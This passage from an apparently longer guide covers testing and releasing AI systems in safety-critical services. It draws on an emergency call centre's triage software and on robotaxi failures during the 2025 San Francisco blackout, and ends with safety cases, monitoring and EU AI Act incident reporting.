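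The pace should match the centre's busiest hour, with interruptions such as a colleague's question or a second ringing line. Some sessions should take place at the end of a night shift and some when it is quiet, because boredom may also reduce vigilance. Staff should know that the test includes errors, but not how many or where. Managers should promise not to discipline staff for their individual results, or call-takers may override everything to protect themselves.

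Other call-takers should handle the same calls without the software, to show how many emergencies people miss on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but the trainee might have made the same mistake without the AI. If call-takers catch 85% of the seeded emergencies without the software and 55% with it, the software accounts for the 30-point difference, and the other 15% are calls hard enough to miss without it.

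The table shows invented results for the call centre, before launch and six months later.

| Measure | Before launch | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: seeded misses corrected within 60 seconds of the call connecting | 55% | 30% |
| Delay: median time from the caller describing the key sign to the corrected level | 14 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Unnecessary overrides: correctly rated emergencies that call-takers downgrade | 1% | 1% |
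| Combined miss rate, if the software misses 5% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Call-takers have 60 seconds to correct the software because an ambulance must be assigned within 90 seconds and the dispatcher needs 30 of them. Any later correction counts as a miss. With 1% unnecessary overrides, call-takers must catch at least 39% of the software's misses to match the current service's 4% miss rate. The service passes before launch but fails six months later, even though the software has not changed. Testers should also count how often call-takers accept the false red warnings.

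Handovers need separate tests. In some calls, testers can switch off the software halfway through and measure how long the call-taker takes to notice, switch to the question cards and ask about anything the software had been tracking. In others, a call-taker who has dismissed a red warning can pass the call to a colleague at the end of the shift, and testers check whether the colleague learns about the warning and asks again about breathing.

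The service should repeat the test with new calls after three and six months, then at least once a year, and report results for new staff separately. It should also repeat the test when the software improves, because staff may become less alert. If an update cuts the software's misses from 5% to 3% of emergencies, but the share of those misses that staff catch falls from 55% to 20%, the share of emergencies missed by both the software and staff rises slightly, from 2.25% to 2.4%.

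Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and practising regularly with the AI switched off. Part of each repeat test should therefore take place without the software, to show whether staff could still run the fallback.

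### Design remedies

Several design changes might keep supervisors alert, but there is little evidence that they do. A service can evaluate a change by giving the changed version to half of the call-takers in a seeded-error test.

Asking for the human judgement first prevents the AI from influencing it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Judging first therefore doesn't stop people from deferring afterwards. The clearest advantage of judging first is that it records an unaided judgement on every case, so managers can see skills declining. On an emergency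 call, it could cause a delay, which the service can limit by acting on the call-taker's first rating at once and letting the software suggest only a higher one.

According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, but his experiment did not test this. The commercial tool in the later mammography experiment showed scores with its marks. These may have helped readers dismiss false alarms, but they could do little for cancers the tool had not marked, which had no scores. Call software has the same problem when it fails to detect an emergency. It would be more useful to show on screen what the software could not assess, for example "no clear audio for the last 20 seconds".

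Limiting alerts saves attention. In the same experiment, readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none, AuntMinnie reports, though the heavily marked cases may also have been harder. But raising the alert threshold leads to more missed cases, which the readers were bad at catching. The researchers advise suppliers to reduce missed cancers first, without adding marks. For the call centre, this means looking for ways to cut false warnings without losing true ones, such as merging repeated warnings about the same call.

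Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, but this could backfire if they have to justify only their disagreements with the AI. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre, warns that staff may find it less risky to agree with a system than to defend overruling it. A manager who reviews overrides should therefore review an equal number of cases in which the call-taker accepted the software's rating, and ask call-takers for their reasons in both.

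## Testing the whole service under disruption

Testers usually examine a model, its users and its fallback while the rest of the service is working normally. For example, they cut one data link but leave the phones working, or they time a remote assistant who has only one car to help. In a real disruption, a single event can disable several parts of a service and increase demand on the others.

A common-cause failure occurs when one event makes several parts or safeguards fail together, usually because they share power, a network, staff or a supplier. Suppose a call centre has two data links, and each is down 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from power cuts that hit both, they are down at once for about nine and a half hours a year. Testing each link alone would show 1% downtime in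 either case.

On 19 July 2022, in record heat, cooling failed at both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. The two were supposed to back each other up, but they had a common-cause failure, which did not involve AI. Staff lost access to patient records and worked on paper, and the trust took weeks to restore all its systems, according to its published review. A test that switched off one data centre at a time on a cool day would not have revealed that heat could stop both.

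### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote assistant, and the car waits for the answer before going. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first statement on the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks when its fleet was small and that they had worked in smaller outages.

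In a later filing with the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It had been calling some cars back since about 3 pm because its own facilities had also lost power.

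The city's account comes mainly from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covers a January hearing at which Waymo withheld its figures as trade secrets. Waymo published some of them three weeks later. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) gives the mayor's account of how the service came to stop.

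| Question | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| How often did cars get stuck? | 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in a fleet of 829 cars; over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself | 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday |
| How often did emergency crews move a car? | Twice, as far as Waymo knows | In at least four incidents |
| Did cars obstruct emergency services? | In a "small number of instances" | An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and cars got in the way at two fires |
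| Why did the service stop? | Waymo paused it as officials urged people to stay off the streets | The mayor says he asked Waymo to remove the cars |

Waymo's count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, while SFMTA says its own records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA also accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The figure of more than 1,500 is the number of stops, although some summaries, including one from the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, give it as the number of stalled cars.

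The 96% figure doesn't show how long the stops lasted, because a car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that drove on after forty. At a March hearing, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, SFCTA reports.

The blackout also made more work for the people who had to deal with the cars. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted this with the 30 seconds he said the law requires, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

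The delayed ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and came across a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a Waymo team would arrive. At one of the fires, the city sent Waymo a message at 5:32 to keep its cars out of the area. At 5:43, dispatchers were calling about a car that completely blocked the street, and one of them was still on hold at 5:53.

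The cars, the assistants and the hotline might each have passed a test on their own. A car can cross a dark junction if an assistant answers promptly, and assistants can answer promptly if only a few cars need them. The hotline is a sensible fallback for a stuck car, but Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests during the blackout had delayed the hotline's answers as well as the assistants'.

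Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Its product director told the hearing that the company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps. SFCTA adds that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

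Marking areas as blacked out should greatly reduce the number of requests for human confirmation, but it removes a human check when the streets are most chaotic. Testers must therefore measure how safely cars cross junctions without that confirmation when the signals are out. They should also deliberately mark an area where the signals still work, and cut the mobile network before the message marking a blacked-out area reaches the cars.

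### How a queue can strand a fleet

An invented example shows how quickly remote assistance can become overloaded. Suppose 800 vehicles share 70 assistants, who are all on duty, serve only this fleet, and each handle one request a minute. A vehicle stops when its software sends a request and drives on once an assistant has dealt with it. The example assumes that nobody takes vehicles off the road.

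If each of the 800 vehicles sends a request every 30 minutes, the assistants receive about 27 a minute, or 38% of the 70 they can handle. If a blackout made each moving vehicle send a request every 5 minutes, and all 800 were moving, the assistants would receive 160 a minute, more than twice their capacity.

Stopped vehicles send no new requests, so the system settles when the moving ones send 70 a minute. At that point, 70 × 5 = 350 vehicles are moving and 450 are stopped. The average stop lasts 450 ÷ 70 = 6.4 minutes. Nearly 390 vehicles are already stopped after ten minutes.

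The queue begins to build only when vehicles send a request about every 10 minutes, three times as often as normal, so a load test at twice the normal rate would not reveal the problem. Testers should keep raising the rate until the service fails, then ask whether a plausible event could produce that rate. They should also vary the handling time. If the confusion on the streets makes each request take two minutes, only 175 vehicles keep moving.

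The same arithmetic gives a limit on fleet size. If each vehicle goes 5 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute to handle, a vehicle needs an assistant for one minute in six. To keep spare capacity, the operator might plan for at most 80% of its assistants, or 56, to be busy at once. They could support 56 × 6 = 336 vehicles. Running all 800 within the same 80% limit would take 167 assistants, or software that makes fewer requests.

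This does not reconstruct the San Francisco blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but not how many were working that evening or how many were helping cars in other cities. Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars.

The real delays may also have had causes other than a shortage of staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made them worse. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one particular car before any of the rest could move. The invented queue leaves out this blocking, since every answer in it gets a vehicle moving.

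### Stranded cars and blocked crews in 2026

Events other than blackouts have since stranded robotaxis. On 31 March, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers on an elevated ring road were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours (The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

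Police reported a system failure and no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says the cars stopped as a precaution after losing their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, and that other vehicles rear-ended some of them. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had not published the cause by September, a month after cars returned to some outer districts.

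If the lost connection was the cause, extra remote assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not have contacted them. A draft national standard in China would require onboard software to handle such a loss by itself. Engineers can test this by cutting the connection at many points on a route, including the middle lane of a fast road, and checking whether the car reaches a safe place to stop.

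Crowds and floods have also left Waymo cars stuck. After the 4 July fireworks in San Francisco, heavy traffic trapped dozens of them, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). On 18 November, cars stopped on flooded streets in the city. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Five days later, the company announced another pause before the next storms (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)).

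A single driverless car can delay emergency crews even when there is no wider disruption. On 1 March, an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, had to reverse and take another street because a Waymo car had frozen across the road, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. San Francisco's head of emergency management told NHTSA in a private meeting that some earlier improvements were "backsliding" (Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*).

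In July, NHTSA described a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded that the companies fix it (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). The same month, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fines for such interference (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

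These reports show that the problem recurs, but not how often emergency crews encounter a stuck car or whether the rate is rising. To find out, a city could have crews press one button on the radio whenever a driverless vehicle delays them, and compare the total with the miles the fleet drives. Crews could record delays caused by human drivers the same way.

### The Texas rules

Texas began enforcing new rules for commercial driverless vehicles on 28 May 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents them as a response to blocked emergency crews, but Texas passed the underlying law in 2025, before the Austin shooting and the San Francisco blackout.

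The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods without a human driver. The company must also give the Department of Public Safety (DPS) a plan that tells emergency crews how to contact its support staff, how to move or tow a vehicle, and how to tell whether the automated system is on. By late February, Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies. In a large disaster, dispatchers might therefore have to ring several hotlines, each with its own queue.

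The law doesn't require companies to rehearse these plans, answer within a set time or limit their fleets. Companies confirm in writing that their vehicles meet the requirements, and the state must approve any complete application. Cities cannot add their own rules, so an Austin official who wants a joint exercise can hold one only if the company agrees to take part.

If its driving system fails, every vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which the law defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a collision. A car that stops in the middle of a junction could meet this definition even if it blocks an ambulance. Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard behind the term needs a minimum requirement for where and how a vehicle may stop.

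The state can suspend or restrict an authorisation if a vehicle's operation has caused serious injury or is likely to. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says the department is unlikely to act in other cases. A car that delays an ambulance might meet this test, depending on the patient's condition, but one that holds up forty buses probably would not. The rules do little to prevent a whole fleet from getting stuck, although they make it easier for a fire crew to move a stuck car.

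### Testing failures together

The first step is to map what each part of the service depends on. The ambulance service from the earlier examples would list the power, networks, map data, people and suppliers that its call software needs, make the same list for its fallback, the printed question cards, and compare the two. It should trace each dependency at least one step further, because two mobile networks may use the same mast, and a neighbouring centre that takes overflow calls may run the same software.

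Testers then make the parts fail on the replica of the centre, first one at a time and then in combination. A service with ten dependencies has 10 single failures, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test. Few services can test them all, so testers should start with the combinations that a single event could cause.

| Shared dependency | Failures to combine | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The building loses mains power, traffic signals fail, and 40% more people call | Every call-taker is using the cards within a minute, and callers wait no longer than the normal limit |
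| Mobile network | The software loses its data link, and crews stop reporting their positions | The screen marks old positions as old, and dispatchers reach every crew by radio |
| Staff | The software fails while a quarter of the shift is away | A named manager can bring in enough trained people within 30 minutes |
| Supplier | An update disables the software here and at the neighbouring centre | Calls overflow to a third centre that doesn't use the software |

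These tests need to include a rise in demand, because events that disable a service often increase the number of people who need it. The call centre normally needs ten people on a shift. Calls take 20% longer with the cards, so it then needs twelve, and a test of the cards on an ordinary afternoon would pass with that number. If 40% more people also call, as in San Francisco, it needs 10 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 16.8, or 17 people.

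With only twelve people, the centre can handle its normal 120 calls an hour using the cards, but 168 would arrive. The fallback is too small unless another centre has agreed to take the other 48. A hospital can calculate its fallback capacity the same way. If nurses can check 30 patients an hour by hand and each patient needs a check every two hours, the ward can look after at most 60 patients while its alarm software is off.

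Outside agencies need to take part in the next stage, because simulation rarely tests whether one organisation can contact another. SFMTA wants driverless taxi companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if asked, on the road. A tabletop exercise can replay the blackout hour by hour, but it doesn't test whether phone calls would get through.

To test the phones, ten dispatchers could call the company's hotline within five minutes while its assistants handle a simulated surge in requests. The company might pass if a person answers each call within 30 seconds and can say where the car is and when it will move. On a closed site, the organisers could also cut the network connection to twenty empty cars and ask a fire crew that has never handled one to move them, using only the written plan.

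Exercises should also record how much time emergency crews spend on the cars. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers worldwide to deal with its vehicles. At the hearing, Mahmood objected that the company still seemed to expect crews to provide roadside assistance and was only training them to do it better. If an exercise passes because firefighters moved every car, it shows that the city can do the company's job, but with crews who may be needed elsewhere.

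Recovery time should run from the first failure until the service is back to normal, which may be long after the software works again. If the call centre falls 48 calls an hour short of demand for two hours, it has 96 people to call back. When the software returns and demand falls to normal, its twelve call-takers can handle 144 calls an hour and receive 120, so clearing the backlog takes four hours, twice as long as the disruption.

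A disruption test of a driverless fleet should measure the time until the last car is out of traffic. SFMTA received most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because a company can stop taking bookings much faster than it can clear the streets. Waymo also let passengers finish trips already under way.

The fleet or caseload should be no larger than the lowest limit found in any of the tests. In the queue example, remote assistance can support a fleet of 336 vehicles, but if tow crews could support only 250, the limit would be 250. The operator should repeat the calculation before it adds vehicles or opens in another city, and whenever an outside agency changes its staffing.

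### Should operators have to prove they are ready for an earthquake?

After the blackout, engineering professor Philip Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require "some sort of proof" that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, favor requiring companies to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

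An earthquake would be a much harder test than the blackout. It can damage power lines, phone masts and roads at once, and companies can't pause service the day before, which Waymo was able to do for the November storms. SFMTA also expects gas leaks and fires, and wants companies to plan how to clear their cars from evacuation routes. Smith notes that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote assistance.

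However, an exercise cannot prove that a service will cope with a real disruption. A fleet that would fail half of all earthquake exercises has an even chance of passing the one the city organises. By the zero-failure formula, showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 exercises without a failure, and no city can close its streets that often. A six-hour exercise with 60 people takes 360 hours of staff time, much of it from crews who would otherwise answer calls. Participants also know the exercise is coming, and the organisers can include only the damage they have thought of.

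A smaller fleet may also lead to more injuries on ordinary days, because Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver. Human drivers would block streets after an earthquake too, although a firefighter can usually wave them on.

A better rule would require evidence of particular abilities and permit a fleet only as large as that evidence supports. SFCTA advocates a similar approach, with permits based on demonstrated performance. Engineers can test hundreds of times, in simulation and on a closed track, whether a car leaves the traffic lane when it has no network connection. Dispatchers can test the hotline every month. A full exercise then needs to cover only what those tests leave out, such as whether the agencies share information and agree on which streets to clear first, and once a year may be enough.

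Suppose a company has 20 tow crews, each of which needs 15 minutes to remove a car, and the city wants its evacuation routes clear within 30 minutes. The crews can remove 40 cars in that time. If 5% of the fleet would get stuck on those routes and need towing, the fleet can have at most 800 cars. If an earthquake would leave 20% stuck, the limit is 200, or fewer if rubble slows the tow trucks. The company should therefore have to justify its estimate of the percentage stuck with tests in which the network is down and some of the roads are closed.

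## Deciding on release and checking the system in use

A fleet limit like this follows directly from a test result, but most release decisions must weigh mixed results. The emergency-call software in the earlier examples helps call-takers miss fewer emergencies overall, but it misses nearly a third of cardiac arrests reported through a translation app and may become a hazard after six months as staff come to rely on it. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It lets the person deciding, and anyone who checks the decision later, see how the results led to the decision.

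A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "call-takers under-triage fewer life-threatening calls with the software than without it". Evidence is a test result or a record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and it is often the weakest part. For example, good results from quiet afternoons support the claim about call-takers only if someone can explain why they would do as well on a busy Saturday night.

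### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a trained model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the method produces 34 items of evidence in total.

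| Stage | What the team does | Example for the call software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decides which of the service's safety requirements the model must meet, allowing for people and other safeguards | A red warning must appear within 10 seconds of the caller describing the key sign |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable limits on performance and robustness, and has experts or a simulation check them | A maximum miss rate for each accent group and noise level |
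| 3. Data | Specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Calls from every type of phone line in the region, rated by clinicians |
| 4. Learning | Trains the model, records the reasons for each choice, and tests it internally | A log of why the developers chose this warning threshold |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers use data that the developers have never seen | The hidden set of calls |
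| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the whole service, plans for wrong outputs, and monitors the assumptions behind the tests | Shadow mode, and a message on screen when the audio link drops |

The data stage can change the result of every later test. Hawkins and colleagues cite a kidney-failure model for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study in which an eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors after the same three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. A team that labels its data carelessly may reject a good model or approve a bad one.

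The team has to decide how much risk is acceptable using sources outside AMLAS, such as the performance of the present service, an existing standard, or the views of experts and users. AMLAS also covers only the model, and mainly models that developers train on labelled examples before release. If the call software runs on another company's language model, the ambulance service and its supplier might not know what was in the training data. The safety case should then state that evidence for stages 3 and 4 is missing, and the service has to rely more on independent tests and restricting the software's use.

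### A short safety case for the call software

The main claim is that, at up to 300 calls an hour, patients who make medical calls in English are at least as safe with version 4.2 of the software as they are now. This claim depends on those in the table, whose results are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call-takers miss fewer life-threatening calls with the software | Seeded-error test: 3.2% missed, or 3.7% if the true catch rate is at the bottom of its likely range; the present rate is 4% | Yes, at launch |
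| False warnings leave enough ambulances free | Shadow mode: red warnings on 2.4% of calls about minor problems; the limit is 3% | Yes |
| The centre can cope if the software fails when demand is 40% above normal | Fallback exercise with 17 call-takers: waiting times stayed within the limit | Yes, if 17 people are available |
| The software recognises emergencies reported through a translation app | 15 misses in 50 calls | No |

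The system missed 15 of 50 calls made through translation apps, so its true miss rate for these calls is probably between 18% and 45%. The calls would count as "English-language" under the main claim because the app speaks English, so the team has to exclude them explicitly. When a caller uses a translation app, the call-taker presses a key, the screen shows "not assessed", and the call-taker works from the question cards.

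The team needs separate evidence that this restriction works, because call-takers may forget to press the key. Suppose 20 life-threatening calls a week come through translation apps. Without the restriction, the software would miss about six of them. If call-takers forget the key 5% of the time, the software would rate one such call a week and miss about one every three weeks. The team can measure how often call-takers forget by including these calls in the seeded-error test.

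The claim about call-takers needs a time limit, because the combined miss rate in the earlier example rose to 4.5% within six months. The approval could lapse after three months unless a repeat of the seeded-error test shows that staff still catch enough of the software's mistakes.

### Four possible decisions

- Refuse: a critical finding remains open and no restriction would reliably avoid it, or there is too little evidence that the software is as safe as the present service.
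- Restrict: the failures occur in situations that staff or ordinary code can recognise, such as calls through a translation app.
- Release in stages: the tests support the claims but depend on assumptions that only live use can check, such as how staff behave after the first few weeks.
- Release fully: evidence from live use supports the claims for all the operating conditions, and the service can quickly go back to working without the software.

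The call software needs both a restriction and a staged release. For the first eight weeks, it could be used only by a group of call-takers who together handle a quarter of the calls. They would take about 250 life-threatening calls a week, and would be expected to under-triage about 8 of them if the software works as well as it did in the tests.

The service needs to agree stopping rules before the first live call. Suppose it will stop if it counts 17 or more misses in any week. If misses are independent, software that works as well as it did in the tests has about a 3% chance of triggering this rule within the eight weeks. If the true miss rate were 8%, or 20 calls a week, the count would reach 17 in about 78% of weeks.

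Hospital records may take four weeks to show which calls were emergencies. At a miss rate of 8%, this delay would mean 40 more under-triaged calls than under the present service before anyone saw the first weekly count. If every call-taker were using the software, it would mean 160. The service therefore also needs rules that work the same day:

- a red warning disappears before the call-taker has responded, even once
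- more than 3% of calls about minor problems get a red warning over a full day
- a patient dies or suffers serious harm, and a first review finds that the software probably contributed

A single death doesn't show that the software is worse than unaided call-takers, who also make fatal mistakes. The service should still pause the release until reviewers know whether the fault could recur.

One named person has to decide on release. For an ambulance service, this could be the medical director, who is responsible for patients' safety. A committee can advise, but if it decides jointly, each member may assume someone else has read the evidence. The duty manager should be able to switch off the software at any hour without asking permission, but only the medical director can approve switching it back on. Nobody should relax a stopping rule during a stage, because the pressure to do so will be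 greatest when the count is close to the limit.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases, arguing that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's public review concluded in 2009 that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

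Independent challenge is the best reply to this criticism. Majumdar and colleagues describe how Israeli intelligence analysts agreed before the 1973 war that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. An ambulance service could give a reviewer from another region the raw test results and two weeks to write the strongest case against release. The medical director would then have to answer each objection in writing. The reviewer should start with the hazard list, because a safety case can be convincing on every hazard it covers and still leave out an important one.

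Independence does not guarantee a proper review. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved it without reading the reports behind it. A service can check its reviewer by planting errors in a copy of the safety case, such as leaving out an accent group or including results from an older software version. If the reviewer misses both errors, the service has little reason to rely on their approval of the rest.

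Hawkins and colleagues recommend matching the independence of a review to how critical the model is, from using separate test data up to using a separate team or organisation. A full independent review would be excessive for software that drafts staff rotas.

### Monitoring after release

The evidence behind a release applies only while its assumptions hold. Hawkins and colleagues require a check on each key assumption while the system is running, and a planned response if one fails. In their example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. This handover also needs testing, since the driver may not be ready to take over.

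The call software relies on assumptions about the mix of callers, the sound quality and the number of calls an hour. The centre can track these daily to get early warning of drift, a gradual change in the calls or in the software's performance on them. If the share of calls with poor audio rises from 5% to 12%, for example, the centre can investigate straight away. But tracking them does not replace comparing ratings with what happened to the patients.

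Data on patient outcomes arrive late, so the most recent weeks usually look better than they were. If a third of missed emergencies come to light only after two weeks, last week's count will be about a third too low. Managers should compare weekly counts taken after the same delay, such as 30 days.

Near misses provide more evidence, and sooner. If a call-taker corrects a "routine" rating for a stroke patient, no harm follows, but the same failure could kill a patient on another shift. The centre can ask staff to mark these calls with one key and have a clinician review a sample each week. Staff will stop reporting them if managers use the reports to assess individuals.

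The centre should also report results separately for each group of callers, although small groups take a long time to assess. A group that makes five life-threatening calls a week, with a miss rate of 4%, would have about ten misses a year. Even if the rate doubled, the centre could need most of a year to be reasonably sure that the rise was not chance. For such groups, it can supplement live monitoring by running a fixed set of recorded calls through the system every month.

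The number of overrides, where a call-taker changes the software's rating, is an imperfect measure of the software's performance because it also depends on the staff. At the catch rates in the earlier seeded-error example, staff would correct about 28 of the software's 50 missed emergencies a week at launch and 15 after six months. A manager who sees only the number of overrides might conclude that the software had improved, when staff were missing more of its mistakes. This is another reason to review accepted ratings as well.

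Under the EU AI Act, providers must follow a written plan when they monitor their systems. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

### Which changes need which tests

AMLAS requires the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A retrained model also needs new verification, and a change outside the software can invalidate earlier results.

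| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or replaces the model, or rewrites its instructions | The hidden call set, with results for each group; every scenario that failed in red-teaming; a short seeded-error test |
| The centre changes the warning threshold | Missed emergencies and false warnings, then the calculation of spare ambulances |
| The centre installs a new telephone system | The accent and noise tests, with calls played through the new lines |
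| Managers change the screens, procedures or staffing | The seeded-error test and the fallback test |
| The service adds a language or a district | External validation and shadow mode, as for a first release |

A change to an underlying language model is easy to miss. The call software may send each transcript to a model that another company runs, and that company may update the model without changing its name. The software supplier might not know about the change, so a promise to announce its own updates is not enough. The contract should name a dated version of the underlying model, require notice before any change, and let the centre keep the old version until it has finished retesting. Sheh and Stanley mention that AI bills of materials, which list a system's components, can make AI tools easier to trace and audit. The service could use such a list to see which outside models to ask about.

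The centre can also check for silent updates itself by sending the software the same 200 recorded calls every night. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same input, so the centre first has to measure the normal variation. Suppose about 4 of the 200 ratings normally change from one night to the next. An alarm set to go off at 12 or more changes would then go off by chance about once every three years, and it would detect an update that altered 10% of the ratings about 98% of the time.

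The alarm shows that the software has changed, but not whether it is better or worse, so it should lead to a full retest. If the software now rates an emergency in the nightly set as "routine", call-takers should switch to the question cards until the retest is complete. The supplier receives the nightly calls, so they must be separate from the hidden test set.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

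Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occur. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include incidents in which the system leads directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because indirect causes count, a provider whose software only advises may still have to report harm that occurred after a call-taker accepted a wrong rating.

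The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the latest permitted times, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident:

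- 15 days for serious incidents in general
- 10 days if the incident may have caused a death
- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement

The word "irreversible" narrows the two-day rule. If a fleet of driverless taxis blocked streets for an evening, the incident would probably not qualify unless the delay caused permanent damage. Under the Commission's draft guidance, infrastructure operators that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as those in the EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73. They would report other incidents under their sector's rules, so they also need to know the deadlines in those rules.

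A provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later. Latham & Watkins note that the draft guidance also tells the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system during the investigation, if the change could affect the analysis. This could conflict with the need for an urgent repair. The call centre can protect patients by switching the software off, while the supplier saves the exact version, the logs and the recordings before changing anything.

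Freshfields says that a deployer has to take over the reporting if it cannot reach the provider, including when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. An ambulance service should therefore record when it contacted the provider and have its own reporting form ready. Once the authorities receive the report, they must take appropriate measures within seven days.

A company that developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it may have to report to the Commission's AI Office instead of the national authority. The European Parliament and Council exclude regulated products and the infrastructure safety components in Annex III from this arrangement.

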